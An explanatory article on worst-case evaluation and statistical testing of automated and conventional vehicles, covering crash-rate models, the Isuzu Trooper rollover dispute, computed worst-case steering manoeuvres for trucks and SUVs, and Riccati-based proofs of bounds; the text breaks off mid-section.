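# Worst-case evaluation of dynamic systems and statistical testing of automated vehicles

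## What is a worst-case evaluation, and how does it differ from a crash rate?

A worst-case evaluation measures the most harmful behaviour that a machine's surroundings could provoke from it. Control engineers, who design the devices that keep aircraft, engines and vehicles steady, have methods for finding that behaviour or for proving a limit on how harmful it can be. Developers of automated vehicles mostly use the crash rate instead, which is the expected number of crashes per mile driven or per encounter with other traffic. A crash rate weights each situation by how often it arises, whereas a worst-case evaluation ignores frequency, so a vehicle can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

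Both measures apply to dynamic systems, whose condition changes over time according to equations. A simple example is a car following another along a straight road. The system's *state* is the set of numbers, such as the gap and the two speeds, that together with future inputs determine what happens next. The *controller* is the software that reads the gap and sets the engine and brake force. A *disturbance* is any input the controller does not choose, here the front driver's acceleration and braking.

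Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, wrote this example out in full. Their state $X$ has five entries: the lead car's acceleration, and the deviations of both speeds, the drive force and the gap from steady driving. Steady driving is 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a gap of two seconds, or 40 metres. Every 0.3 seconds the state moves on by the rule

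$$X(k+1) = A\,X(k) + B\,u(k)$$

where $u(k)$ is the part of the lead driver's next acceleration that the present state does not fix, and $B$ feeds it into the right entry. The controller has no symbol of its own because its settings are already inside the matrix $A$. This is a *closed loop*: the equation describes the car and its controller acting on each other. The difference shows in how crashes came about when Zhao and colleagues biased their simulations towards dangerous driving. Often the lead car first sped up, the follower accelerated to close the widening gap, and the lead car then braked hard just as the follower overshot. A study of the brakes alone would not turn that up.

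Three questions about the pair of cars need separate answers. Write $w$ for everything the lead driver does during one encounter, $W$ for the *disturbance set*, which is the collection of all the $w$ that the analysis allows, and $J(w)$ for the harm that results. Let harm be the speed at which the follower hits the car in front, with zero for no collision. Whether a crash can happen at all is a matter of existence:

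$$\text{is there a } w \in W \text{ with } J(w) > 0\,?$$

How bad it can get is a maximum, the *worst case*:

$$J^{*} = \max_{w \in W} J(w)$$

How often it happens is a probability, which requires a model $p(w)$ of how likely each behaviour of the lead driver is:

$$\gamma = P\big(J(w) > 0\big) = \int_{J(w)>0} p(w)\,dw$$

Multiplying $\gamma$ by the number of encounters per mile gives a crash rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) similarly divides the field into finding any failure (falsification), estimating the probability of failure, and finding the most likely failure. The last task matches none of the three formulas because it maximises $p(w)$ over the crashes, regardless of severity.

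The engineer chooses $J$, and the worst case depends on that choice. Zhao and colleagues also count "conflicts", in which the gap shrinks below 30 feet (9 metres). The behaviour that produces the closest approach may not produce the hardest impact.

### Lower and upper bounds

The set $W$ usually contains infinitely many behaviours, so nobody can try them all. If an engineer simulates a million of them and finds a crash at 8 metres per second, then $J^{*}$ is at least 8. This value is a *lower bound* on the worst case. Further searching can raise the bound but cannot rule out a worse crash. A search that finds no crash leaves the bound at zero.

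An *upper bound* takes an argument that covers every member of $W$ at once. For a simple enough controller the argument is short. Suppose the following car copies the speed of the lead car exactly, 1.5 seconds late, and both start at 20 metres per second with 40 metres between them. Let $D(t)$ be the distance the lead car has covered by time $t$. Once the delay has passed, the follower has covered 30 metres plus $D(t-1.5)$, so that

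$$\text{gap}(t) = 40 - 30 + \big[D(t) - D(t-1.5)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the distance the lead car travelled in the last 1.5 seconds. As long as the lead car doesn't reverse, this distance cannot be negative, so the gap never drops below 10 metres, however the lead driver brakes or accelerates. The worst case is zero, and establishing this required no simulation.

The proof assumes that the follower can brake as hard as the lead car, so $W$ must exclude any lead car that slows down faster than the follower can. Simulations by Zhao and colleagues put the braking limit at 9.81 metres per second squared. If we use that limit and expand $W$ to include a lead car that runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead, the follower travels 30 metres before it reacts, brakes over the remaining 10, and hits the lead car at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 9.81 \times 10} \approx 14$ metres per second, about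 51 km/h. The worst case went from no crash to a serious one because the disturbance set grew, while the car and its software stayed the same.

Proofs about realistic vehicles seldom give the exact worst case. If the best available proof excludes impacts above 12 metres per second and the worst crash found so far is at 8, the true worst case is between those speeds. Engineers call the gap between the proved bound and the true worst case *conservatism*; here it is at most 4 metres per second.

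A crash rate depends just as heavily on its probability model. Zhao and colleagues fitted theirs to 163,332 car-following episodes, recorded by instrumented cars in a programme based in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In the model, the lead car's next acceleration is a linear function of its present acceleration and speed, plus a normally distributed random term. Ordinary driving dominates such a fit, but crashes come from violent braking, which is rare in any record. The estimate therefore relies on the assumed normal distribution where there are the fewest data to support it. Zhao (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, also assumes that people drive around an automated car as they would around any other. The same car would have a different $\gamma$ in a town with rougher drivers, or in one where people learn to cut in front of a cautious automated car.

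### Four ways of testing a vehicle

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) sorts the existing ways of testing automated vehicles into four groups. The dissertation and the car-following paper use the same groups.

| Method | Source of the situations | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test matrix | Crash records and expert judgement | Quick and repeatable | Fixed in advance; may miss the ways automated cars fail |
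| Field operational test | Ordinary driving on public roads | Real traffic | Slow and expensive |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Random draws from a model fitted to field data | Keeps the frequencies of real traffic | Most runs contain nothing dangerous |
| Worst-case scenario evaluation | Optimisation on a model of the vehicle and its controller | Exposes weak points | Leaves out how likely the situation is |

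A test matrix is a fixed list of test scenarios. When Zhao described it, the automatic emergency braking protocol of Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety, used three lead-car behaviours: standing still, driving slowly at constant speed, and braking at a constant rate. It did not include the speed-up-then-brake pattern that the simulated follower failed to handle. Zhao likens this kind of test to an exam whose questions the students know beforehand, since a manufacturer can tune its software to the list. The list is also based on crash records, which mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers.

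Field tests avoid the problem of tests that are known in advance, but crashes are rare. Zhao and colleagues calculate from 2013 US figures that there is one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles and one fatal crash per 99 million miles. An average driver would take 38 years to cover the first distance and about 7,000 years to cover the second. Simulated miles are easier to accumulate, but crashes are no more frequent in them. Woodrooffe and colleagues, in a study that Zhao cites, partly avoided this problem by generating 1.5 million scenarios from recorded conflicts to test braking systems on heavy trucks.

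Zhao and colleagues object that worst-case evaluation "may not be the fairest way to compare different designs". Their objection holds if, for example, design A crashes only when the car ahead stops abruptly, hitting it at 14 metres per second, while design B bumps the car ahead at 2 metres per second every few weeks in slow queues. Worst-case evaluation would favour B because its crashes are milder, even though A has the lower crash rate. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the search for the worst scenario may take very long or fail when the control software is a black box or runs to millions of lines.

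The car-following paper goes further and states that worst-case results give no information about real-world risk. This holds for a search that ends with one bad manoeuvre, because a single crash of unknown likelihood says nothing about $\gamma$. It is too strong for a proof. If no behaviour in $W$ leads to a crash, then crashes can come only from outside $W$, and

$$\gamma \le P(w \notin W)$$

How useful that is depends on whether anyone can estimate the right-hand side. Zhao and colleagues were also arguing for their own method, and they drew up their table of weaknesses with that in mind. Their method uses importance sampling, which draws dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards.

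### The Isuzu Trooper

Ma and Peng, who wrote one of the first algorithms for computing a vehicle's worst manoeuvre, cite a public dispute in which the two sides answered different questions about the same car. The dispute concerned the 1995 and 1996 models of the Isuzu Trooper, a sport-utility vehicle, although Ma and Peng date it to 1992. The magazine that condemned those models had earlier recommended the Trooper based on its tests of the 1992 model.

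In August 1996, Consumer Reports drivers took the Isuzu Trooper through a short course that imitates swerving around a child in the road by steering left, sharply right, then left again. *Isuzu Trooper and Acura SLX Not Acceptable, Tests Reveal Rollover Risk* (1996) reports that the car tipped far up on two wheels at about 33 mph (53 km/h) and threatened to roll over completely. Only one other vehicle had done as badly on that course in eight years. The magazine's technical director, David Pittle, argued that a car that tips like this has no place on the road. His argument depends only on the existence of such a failure, regardless of how often it happens.

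Isuzu replied with frequencies. Its *Response to Consumers Reports Study* (1996) cited insurance records in which the Trooper did better than average for injury and property loss. In July 1997, a company statement published as The Auto Channel's *NHTSA Clears Isuzu Trooper* (1997) argued that eleven months had passed without one confirmed injury from a rollover of the predicted kind. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 35,000 of the vehicles were on American roads. Consumer Reports had itself acknowledged that no meaningful accident statistics existed yet. Zero injuries among 35,000 cars in roughly a year rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only injury rates above about one per 12,000 cars a year.

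Isuzu also complained that drivers could tip the car on the course, knowingly or not, by the way they steered. This is a dispute about which steering inputs belong in the disturbance set. CBS News' *Jury Clears Consumer Reports* recounts that Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, counted lifted wheels in 75 of 192 runs. A single run is enough to establish an existence claim, provided that a real driver in an emergency might steer that way.

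The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran its own tests and declined to open a defect investigation. Trooper sales had fallen to 4,313 in the first half of 1997, from 9,290 a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Finds Isuzu Trooper Defect-Free*. Isuzu sued, and in 2000 a jury found eight of 17 disputed statements false but awarded no damages.

NHTSA later took up both questions with better instruments. Boyd, in *NHTSA's NCAP Rollover Resistance Rating System*, describes tests of 25 vehicles in which a machine turned the steering wheel, so that no driver could influence the result. The tests used two manoeuvres, each with a light and a heavy load. The Trooper, tested as one model with its Acura twin, was one of only three vehicles that tipped up in all four combinations. In the more severe manoeuvre, the "fishhook", the machine steers one way, then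 the other way when the body leans furthest. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program; Rollover Resistance* (2003) calls that timing an objective "worst case" for all vehicles. Strictly, it gives a lower bound on the worst case, since other steering patterns might be worse, and Boyd reports that some vehicles tipped up at a smaller steering angle but not at a larger one.

The agency then compared the tip-ups with police records of tens of thousands of single-vehicle crashes. After it accounted for each vehicle's width and the height of its centre of gravity, a tip-up in the fishhook raised the predicted risk of rolling over in a crash only slightly, equivalent to less than half a star on a five-star scale. Fewer than five per cent of rollovers happen as they do in the test, on open road with only tyre friction acting on the car. In nearly all the others, the vehicle trips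 on a kerb, soft soil or another obstacle.

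## How did control engineers compute the worst manoeuvre for a vehicle?

Test engineers designed harsh manoeuvres by hand long before anyone computed them. In *Measurement of Vehicle Response in Severe Braking and Steering Maneuvers*, Dugoff, Segel and Ervin (1971) at the Highway Safety Research Institute (later the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, UMTRI) chose six manoeuvres that take a car to its limits and tried them on four cars. This line of work also produced the "drastic maneuver", a violent combination of steering and braking.

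NHTSA borrowed the approach in 1971 to investigate the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined car whose handling the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had attacked. According to NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972), the agency left the human driver out of the tests because it could not measure a driver's inputs and reactions. It put six cars through the same kinds of steering and braking inputs and judged the Corvair at least as good as some of its contemporaries. NHTSA conceded that nobody had validated these tests or correlated them with actual driving. The more important weakness here is that an engineer had picked the inputs by judgement. A sequence that upsets a Volkswagen may leave a Ford Falcon undisturbed, because each car's body sways at its own frequency.

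Computing the manoeuvre separately for each vehicle removes that weakness. *Worst-Case Evaluation Methods for Vehicle Control Systems* (1996), from the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Michigan, applied this approach to a passenger car under automatic steering. Ma and Peng published two fuller accounts in 1999. *A Worst-Case Evaluation Method for Dynamic Systems* presents the theory, and *Worst-Case Vehicle Evaluation Methodology*, in the journal Vehicle System Dynamics, applies it to a heavy truck and to a car with a stability controller.

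### The linear case

The theory has an exact answer when the model is linear, meaning that the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state and the disturbance:

$$\dot x = A x + E w$$

Here $x$ holds the deviations from steady driving and $w$ is the disturbance. The controller's settings are inside $A$, as they were in the car-following model. The worst disturbance over a period $T$ is the one that maximises

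$$J = \int_0^T \left( x^\top Q x - w^\top R w \right) dt$$

The matrix $Q$ defines which deviations count as harm. For a car that steers itself, $Q$ might be chosen so that harm is measured by the squared distance from the centre of the lane. The matrix $R$ sets a penalty on the size of the disturbance. Some penalty or limit is necessary because, in a linear model, doubling the disturbance doubles every deviation it causes, so the harm would otherwise have no maximum.

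The maximising disturbance turns out to be a feedback law, which means that its value at each moment depends only on the state at that moment:

$$w = R^{-1} E^\top P\, x$$

The matrix $P$ comes from a Riccati equation, solved backwards from $P = 0$ at the end of the period:

$$-\dot P = A^\top P + P A + Q + P E R^{-1} E^\top P$$

Control engineers use almost the same equation to design controllers, but with a minus sign on the last term, because a controller makes the deviations smaller. With the plus sign, $P$ grows without limit if $R$ is too small, and the equation then has no solution over a long period. Some proofs of safety rely on this fact.

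As a one-dimensional example, the law can be applied to a deviation $x$ that would die away without the disturbance $w$, following $\dot x = -x + w$, with $Q = 1$ and $R = 2$. Over a long period $P$ settles at $2 - \sqrt 2$, or about 0.59, and the worst disturbance is $w = 0.29\,x$. This disturbance always pushes $x$ further from zero, and it slows the return to normal from a rate of 1 to about 0.71. When the vehicle starts in steady driving, however, $x$ is zero, so the formula gives no disturbance. The search methods for realistic vehicles have a related difficulty with their starting points.

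### One player or two, with or without preview

Ma and Peng distinguish four cases. In the one-player problem the controller is already designed, and only the disturbance is free to vary. This is the right problem for judging a finished product. In the two-player problem a control input $u$ is free as well, and it works to make the same quantity small:

$$\dot x = A x + B u + E w, \qquad J = \int_0^T \left( x^\top Q x + u^\top S u - w^\top R w \right) dt$$

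The solution is a pair of feedback laws. The disturbance keeps the form it had before, the control is $u = -S^{-1} B^\top P x$, and the Riccati equation gains a term for the control:

$$-\dot P = A^\top P + P A + Q - P \left( B S^{-1} B^\top - E R^{-1} E^\top \right) P$$

When a vehicle performs badly, a two-player formulation can help its makers determine whether the software is at fault. If the deviations stay large even under the best possible control for the chosen weights, the remedy probably lies in the tyres, brakes or suspension. If they shrink, a better controller could have handled the manoeuvre.

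Each of these problems has a version with *preview*, in which the controller knows the disturbance a short time before it reaches the vehicle. A camera or a digital map can supply the curvature of the road ahead in this way, though nothing comparable exists for a gust of wind. With a preview of $h$ seconds, the disturbance between now and $h$ seconds from now is already settled, and the only part still open is its value at the far end of that window. The worst choice then depends on the state and on everything already in the window:

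$$w(t+h) = K_0\, x(t) + \int_0^{h} K(s)\, w(t+s)\, ds$$

The gains $K_0$ and $K(s)$ come from a Riccati equation for an enlarged state that includes the contents of the window. In the two-player version, the controller's law has the same two parts.

In the automatic steering example, a car travels at 32 metres per second (115 km/h) with a preview of 50 milliseconds, which covers 1.6 metres of road at that speed. The disturbance that Ma and Peng computed jumps instantly back and forth between its upper and lower limits.

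Such switching is what one should expect whenever a fixed limit takes the place of the price $R$. In a linear model, the deviation at time $T$ is a sum of the effects of all earlier disturbances. If $g(s)$ is the deviation that remains $s$ seconds after a brief unit kick, then

$$y(T) = \int_0^T g(T-t)\, w(t)\, dt$$

If $w$ is confined between $-w_{\max}$ and $w_{\max}$, the integral is largest when the integrand is as large as possible at every moment. The worst disturbance therefore equals $w_{\max}$ whenever $g(T-t)$ is positive and $-w_{\max}$ whenever $g(T-t)$ is negative.

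Well-timed steering can make a vehicle lean considerably further. Suppose a car body sways like a weight on a spring, each swing 53 per cent as large as the one before, and its steady lean under constant steering is 1. Steering applied suddenly and then held produces a peak of 1.53, because the body overshoots. Reversing the steering at the moment of greatest lean, as in NHTSA's fishhook test, raises the peak to 2.33. A sustained sinusoidal input at the frequency that causes the most lean raises it to 2.55. Repeated reversals, each timed to the body's swing, approach 3.22. All four inputs have the same amplitude, so a test that used only sudden, held steering would produce less than half of the possible lean.

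### Computing the input for a realistic vehicle

These formulas do not work for a model with realistic tyres. A tyre's sideways force grows with steering only up to a point, then levels off or falls, and it is zero when the wheel leaves the ground. A model that includes such effects has the general form $\dot x = f(x, w)$, with harm accumulating at some rate $\ell(x, w)$, and its worst manoeuvre cannot be found by solving a Riccati equation. Ma and Peng replaced the formula with the following loop.

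1. Pick a starting disturbance, such as a step or a sinusoid, and simulate the vehicle forward from time 0 to $T$. Store the state at every time step.
2. At each stored state, change every state variable and every disturbance by a small amount in turn, and record how $f$ and $\ell$ respond. This numerical differentiation gives the matrices $F = \partial f/\partial x$ and $G = \partial f/\partial w$, together with the slopes $\ell_x$ and $\ell_w$ of the harm.
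3. Solve the equation for the *costate* $\lambda$ backwards in time, starting from $\lambda(T) = 0$:

$$\dot\lambda = -F^\top \lambda - \ell_x$$

4. Use the costate to find out how the disturbance at each moment affects the total harm. The slope is $G^\top \lambda + \ell_w$. Raise the disturbance where the slope is positive, lower it where the slope is negative, and keep it within its limits.
5. Return to the first step with the new disturbance, and stop when the harm no longer increases.

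The method relies on the costate, which measures how much extra harm a small change in the state at a given moment would cause by the end of the manoeuvre. That harm depends on everything that happens after the change, so engineers solve the costate equation backwards from the end.

Using the costate also greatly reduces the amount of computing. A five-second manoeuvre in steps of a hundredth of a second has 500 steering values, and varying each of them separately would take 500 further simulations in every round of the loop. With the costate, the work in each round depends mainly on the number of state variables. A vehicle model with 66 state variables needs about 66 extra evaluations of $f$ at each time step, which is roughly the work of 66 simulations, however finely the engineer divides up the steering.

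The loop doesn't require written equations for the vehicle, but it does need a simulation that the engineer can start from any state, because numerical differentiation involves changing the state and observing the result. Later users of the method had trouble with this requirement.

### A truck at 60 mph

The main test case in Vehicle System Dynamics is a truck model with 33 degrees of freedom (independent ways its parts can move). Ma and Peng compared the computed steering with two simpler inputs at 60 mph (97 km/h). All angles are steering-wheel angles.

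| Input | Largest steering angle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 160° | Rolls over |
| Step | 130° | Stays upright |
| Sinusoid | 130° | Stays upright |
| Computed steering | 130° | Rolls over |
| Computed steering, with braking up to 120 psi | 29° | Rolls over |

A tester using only the step inputs would place the limit between 130 and 160 degrees, and the sinusoid would not contradict that estimate. The computed input shows that the limit is at or below 130 degrees. As with the swaying car body, the amplitude is the same and only the timing differs.

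Braking changes the result far more than timing does. When the driver can also brake, at pressures up to 120 psi (8.3 bar), the steering angle needed to roll the truck falls to less than a quarter of what it was. One reason is that braking uses some of a tyre's limited grip, which leaves less to hold the vehicle sideways. The driver can also time when to press or release the pedal. Tests that examined steering and braking separately would have missed the combination, which is much more dangerous than either alone at these levels.

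This result also shows how much any one figure from such an analysis depends on which behaviour the disturbance set admits, as with the Isuzu Trooper. For example, saying that a truck is safe up to a certain number of degrees means little without specifying how the driver may use the accelerator and brake.

### A stability controller that passed its tests

The second case study concerns a car with active yaw control, which is designed to keep the car turning at the rate the driver is asking for, so that it neither spins nor slides straight on. The measure of failure is the *sideslip angle*, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. In ordinary driving it is a few degrees.

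The controller handled the standard manoeuvres. Ma and Peng then computed an input within the same limits, which were 0.05 radians of steering (about 3 degrees at the front wheels) and 300 psi (21 bar) of brake pressure. With this input the sideslip reached about 60 degrees, an angle at which a car is travelling more sideways than forwards and its driver has lost control.

Since the limits were the same, the failure must come from the order and timing of the inputs, not their harshness. A controller is sensitive to order and timing in ways that a vehicle without one is not, because it starts and stops acting at certain thresholds and responds to measurements that are already slightly out of date. An input that interacts badly with these features may look unremarkable, so an engineer who knows the car but not the code would have little chance of guessing it.

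### From Michigan to production cars

Peng's group then applied the method to sport-utility vehicles, whose height makes them prone to rolling over. Ungoren, Peng and Milot (2001), in *Rollover Propensity Evaluation of an SUV Equipped with a TRW VSC System*, worked with the parts supplier TRW on a large, high-volume model with a stability controller intended for production. They studied how speed and road conditions affect the vehicle's tendency to roll, and whether the controller changes it. Ungoren and Peng (2004), in *Evaluation of Vehicle Dynamic Control for Rollover Prevention*, combined three kinds of trial in one procedure: standard manoeuvres, computed worst cases, and runs in which a simulated driver tries to follow a path. The runs with a simulated driver can expose a failure that computed steering cannot, because a controller might keep the car upright against every steering input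 by braking so hard that the car no longer goes where the driver needs it to.

*Development and Evaluation of Integrated Chassis Control Systems* (Kou, 2010), a doctoral thesis that Peng supervised, gives the fullest published account of the later method. Kou simulated the vehicles in CarSim, a commercial package, and designed the stability controllers under test as part of the thesis. CarSim did not let the user start a simulation from an arbitrary state, so Kou could not use methods that require this. Kou instead treated the steering angles at a series of moments as unknowns in an ordinary optimisation problem, with limits on the angle and on how fast a person can turn the wheel. *Worst-case evaluation for integrated chassis control systems* (Kou, Peng and Jung, 2008) had already used this formulation.

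Control engineers used two search methods to find the worst manoeuvre. Sequential quadratic programming builds an approximation from estimated slopes and curvature around the current input, then jumps to the best point on that approximation. Mesh adaptive direct search uses no slopes. It tries neighbouring inputs on a grid and adjusts the grid spacing during the search. For one vehicle at 82 km/h, both methods started from the same steering input and ended in a rollover, but the final steering inputs were clearly different. Sequential quadratic programming needed 2,019 simulations, and mesh adaptive direct search needed 729. In another comparison, computed steering rolled a vehicle at a speed 10 km/h lower than one at which it had not rolled over in the standard fishhook manoeuvre.

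In the most informative experiment, Kou compared four ways of preventing a large SUV from rolling over. One adjusts only the stiffness of the dampers. The others brake a single wheel, brake several wheels with the anti-lock system working, or brake several wheels and allow them to lock. Kou tried each at 80, 90, 100 and 110 km/h and recorded the largest roll angle.

| Control strategy | Standard NHTSA manoeuvres | Computed steering |
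|---|---|---|
| Dampers only | Rolls over at all four speeds | Rolls over at all four speeds |
| Single wheel, anti-lock on | 10.1° to 13.4° | Rolls over at all four speeds |
| Several wheels, anti-lock on | 9.5° and 10.0° at the two lower speeds; rolls over at the two higher | Rolls over at all four speeds |
| Several wheels, anti-lock off | 9.1° to 11.0° | 10.2° to 11.3° |

On the standard manoeuvres, single-wheel braking looks acceptable and better than braking several wheels with the anti-lock system on. Under the computed worst-case steering, both fail everywhere, and only the design that lets the wheels lock still works. Engineers normally avoid locking the wheels because it leaves the driver with little steering. Kou attributes the result to the anti-lock system releasing brake pressure just when the vehicle needs a large braking force to reduce its cornering forces.

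The worst-case steering has to be recomputed for every design. Kou took the input that had rolled the version of the vehicle that brakes a single wheel and applied it to the version that brakes several wheels with the anti-lock system on. The second version did not roll over, but a new search on it found an input that did roll it. A published list of worst cases would therefore lose its value as soon as the suppliers changed their software.

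Lapapong, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Zero-moment point determination of worst-case manoeuvres leading to vehicle wheel lift*, avoided the large search by considering only sinusoidal steering. They borrowed the zero-moment point from work on walking robots. It is the point on the ground about which the tipping effects of gravity and acceleration cancel, and a wheel lifts when it moves outside the track of the wheels. From the frequency response of a linear vehicle model, they calculated how much steering lifts a wheel and compared it with the amount at which the tyres start to skid. If skidding comes first, the vehicle slides and stays upright. They then checked the predicted manoeuvres in CarSim.

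A frequency sweep is unlikely to miss the worst frequency because it varies only one number. But it tests only sinusoids, and in the example of the swaying body, the worst sinusoid produced about four-fifths as much lean as well-timed reversals. The linear model also introduces error near the limit of grip.

### Is a "safe" steering angle safe?

Ma and Peng made a table of maximum safe steering angles for the truck and took it to show "guaranteed safe operation". In a thesis, Kou similarly claims that "no rollover can occur" below a curve of the smallest steering angle that rolls an SUV at each speed. Kou suggests that software could prevent steering beyond this curve in a car whose steering wheel has no mechanical link to the road wheels.

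The search alone does not provide such a guarantee. Let $a^*$ be the smallest steering limit at which *some* permitted input rolls the vehicle. Rollover remains possible at every higher limit, because raising the limit only adds permitted inputs. If a search finds a rollover at 29 degrees, then $a^*$ is at most 29. If it finds none at 28 degrees, $a^*$ could still be 28 or less, because the search may have missed a worse input. The angles in the table are therefore upper bounds on the safe angle, but a driver or steering software needs a lower bound.

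The harm found this way is again only a lower bound on the worst case. Each round of the loop follows the slope of the harm upward from the current input, and the loop stops where every small change reduces the harm. A very different input may cause much more harm. Some starting inputs even prevent the search from starting. If harm is the squared roll angle and the truck is running straight, a small steering input changes the harm in proportion to the square of that input, so the slope is zero and the loop stops at once. Kou also reports poor results from a search that began with no steering.

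The thesis contains good evidence that this problem is real. For a mid-sized SUV at 80 km/h, Kou ran the search from five different starting inputs:

| Starting input | Largest roll angle after the search |
|---|---|
| NHTSA fishhook | 14.6° |
| NHTSA sine with dwell | 13.9° |
| Sinusoids of 0.1 to 0.5 Hz | 13.8° |
| Result of a search on a simpler vehicle model | 14.7° |
| Switching input from linear theory | Rollover |

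Four searches ended within one degree of each other, at about 15 degrees, which an engineer who stopped there might well have taken for the true maximum. The fifth search started from the formula for the linear case, in which the steering switches between its limits according to the sign of $g(T-t)$, and it found a manoeuvre that rolled the vehicle over. The linear theory was therefore useful as a source of starting points, even for a vehicle far outside its assumptions. But the procedure does not show whether a sixth starting point would have led to a rollover for one of the vehicles that survived.

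In the comparison of the four control strategies, the rollovers are firm results about the simulated SUV, because each was produced by a known input. The evidence for the design that lets its wheels lock is weaker, because it rests on searches that found no rollover. The ranking may be right, and a designer has good reason to prefer a controller that withstands an extensive search. But the ranking remains a judgement, and a longer search could overturn it by finding one steering input that rolls the vehicle over.

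Kou acknowledges that local searches cannot guarantee finding the worst input. Dynamic programming can, because it divides the state into a grid and works backwards through every possibility. However, nine grid points for each of 66 state variables would give about $10^{63}$ combinations, more than any computer can store. The grid also reduces accuracy, even on a small problem. In Kou's test case, which had a single state variable and aimed to minimise an objective function, dynamic programming on a nine-point grid returned 1.42, while the two local searches both found 1.35. According to Kou, an earlier thesis by Ungoren used *iterative* dynamic programming, which repeats the backward calculation and improves the trajectory each time. Kou ran this method on a simplified vehicle with three degrees of freedom to generate starting inputs for CarSim, and it is the source of the 14.7 degrees in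 the table.

Comparing results across steering limits takes little computation and can expose some failed searches. Because a wider limit includes every input that a narrower one allows, the harm found at 130 degrees should never be less than the harm found at 120. If it is, the search at 130 failed to find the worst input, and the engineer can restart it from the input found at 120. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the searches succeeded, since they may all have missed the same manoeuvre.

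Kou proposes using a safety factor to cover the remaining difference between the worst input found and the true worst one. Structural engineers use safety factors for the strength of steel, but they have broken many samples and know how much the strength varies. Kou's factor would have to cover the difference between the worst manoeuvre found and one that nobody has found. In the experiment with five starting points, that difference was between a lean of 14.7 degrees and the vehicle rolling onto its side.

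## How can one prove that nothing worse can happen?

To prove an upper bound on the worst case, control engineers usually track a single number that behaves like energy stored in the vehicle's deviations from steady driving. If they can show that disturbances increase this number no faster than a certain rate, they have proved a limit on the effect of every disturbance, including those nobody has thought of. The calculation is exact for a linear model with known parameters. With uncertain parameters or realistic tyres, it can still give a bound, but the bound is usually higher than the true worst case.

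### Measuring disturbance and response

The usual measure of the size of a disturbance $w$ that lasts from time 0 to $T$ is

$$\|w\| = \left( \int_0^T w^\top w \, dt \right)^{1/2}$$

Engineers call the square of this number the energy of the signal, although its unit is seldom the joule. Let $y = Cx$ be the output, meaning the deviations that matter, and let the vehicle start in steady driving with $x(0) = 0$. Two gains are then of interest, and Seiler, Moore and colleagues, in *Finite Horizon Robustness Analysis of LTV Systems Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, show how to bound both:

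$$\text{energy gain} = \max_{w \neq 0} \frac{\|y\|}{\|w\|}, \qquad \text{final-output gain} = \max_{w \neq 0} \frac{|y(T)|}{\|w\|}$$

One can use a final-output gain to rule out a crash. Suppose $y$ is the number of metres by which the gap to the car ahead has shrunk, the gain is 4, and the disturbance set contains every $w$ of size 5 or less. The gap at time $T$ has then shrunk by at most 20 metres, so a follower that started 40 metres behind is still at least 20 metres behind. Repeating the calculation for earlier end times covers the moments before $T$. If $y$ contains the whole state, the same bound describes a ball around steady driving that contains the *reachable set*, which is every state that the allowed disturbances can bring about. The ball is an *over-approximation* because it usually contains other states as well.

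Measuring disturbances by their energy simplifies the mathematics, but a steering wheel or a brake pedal has a limit on amplitude. For example, suppose a deviation follows $\dot x = -0.5x + w$, so that it dies away without a disturbance, and $w$ stays between $-1$ and $1$ for ten seconds. The largest $x$ that any such disturbance can produce is 1.99. To use the gain, the engineer has to replace the amplitude limit with the energy limit it implies, $\|w\| \le \sqrt{10}$. The final-output gain is almost exactly 1, so the bound is 3.16. This is about 59% higher than the true worst case because the energy limit also allows inputs that are concentrated in the last moments and reach about three times the amplitude limit.

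### The bounded real lemma

To check whether the energy gain is below some number $g$, one can ask whether $\int (y^\top y - g^2 w^\top w)\,dt$ is negative for every disturbance other than zero. This is the quadratic harm that Ma and Peng maximised, with $Q = C^\top C$ and the penalty $R = g^2 I$. The corresponding Riccati equation is

$$-\dot P = A^\top P + P A + C^\top C + \frac{1}{g^2} P E E^\top P, \qquad P(T) = 0$$

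According to the *bounded real lemma*, the energy gain over the period is below $g$ if and only if this equation has a solution from $T$ back to 0. If $g$ is too small, $P$ grows without limit somewhere on the way. Seiler and colleagues prove a general version for models whose matrices change with time. They find the gain by bisection, raising $g$ when there is no solution back to time 0 and lowering it when there is, until the highest $g$ that fails is close to the lowest that works.

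One half of the lemma takes three lines to prove. Define the stored energy as $V = x^\top P x$. Differentiating it and substituting the Riccati equation gives

$$\dot V + y^\top y - g^2 w^\top w = -g^2 \left| w - \frac{1}{g^2} E^\top P x \right|^2 \le 0$$

Now integrate from 0 to $T$. The stored energy is zero at the start because $x(0) = 0$, and zero at the end because $P(T) = 0$, which leaves

$$\int_0^T y^\top y\, dt \;\le\; g^2 \int_0^T w^\top w\, dt$$

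This argument covers every disturbance because it doesn't depend on which one occurred. The squared term vanishes only when $w = g^{-2} E^\top P x$, the worst disturbance in Ma and Peng's linear theory. The search for the worst input and the proof that nothing is worse therefore use the same matrix $P$.

For driving that continues indefinitely, $P$ settles to a constant and $\dot P$ drops out. *Policy Optimization for $\mathcal{H}_2$ Linear Control with $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) states the lemma for this case: if the undisturbed system is stable, the gain is below $g$ exactly when the steady equation has a solution $P \ge 0$ for which $A + g^{-2} E E^\top P$ is also stable. This matrix describes the vehicle under the worst disturbance, so the condition means that deviations die away even then. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory*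 (2019) gives an equivalent form that replaces the equation with a matrix inequality that is linear in the unknowns. Standard optimisation software can solve such inequalities, and most extensions to uncertain vehicles depend on them.

### When the penalty is too small

The deviation $\dot x = -0.5x + w$ shows what goes wrong if $g$ is too low. A constant disturbance of 1 settles $x$ at 2, and disturbances that change faster have less effect, so the energy gain over a long period is 2. The steady Riccati equation and its solutions are

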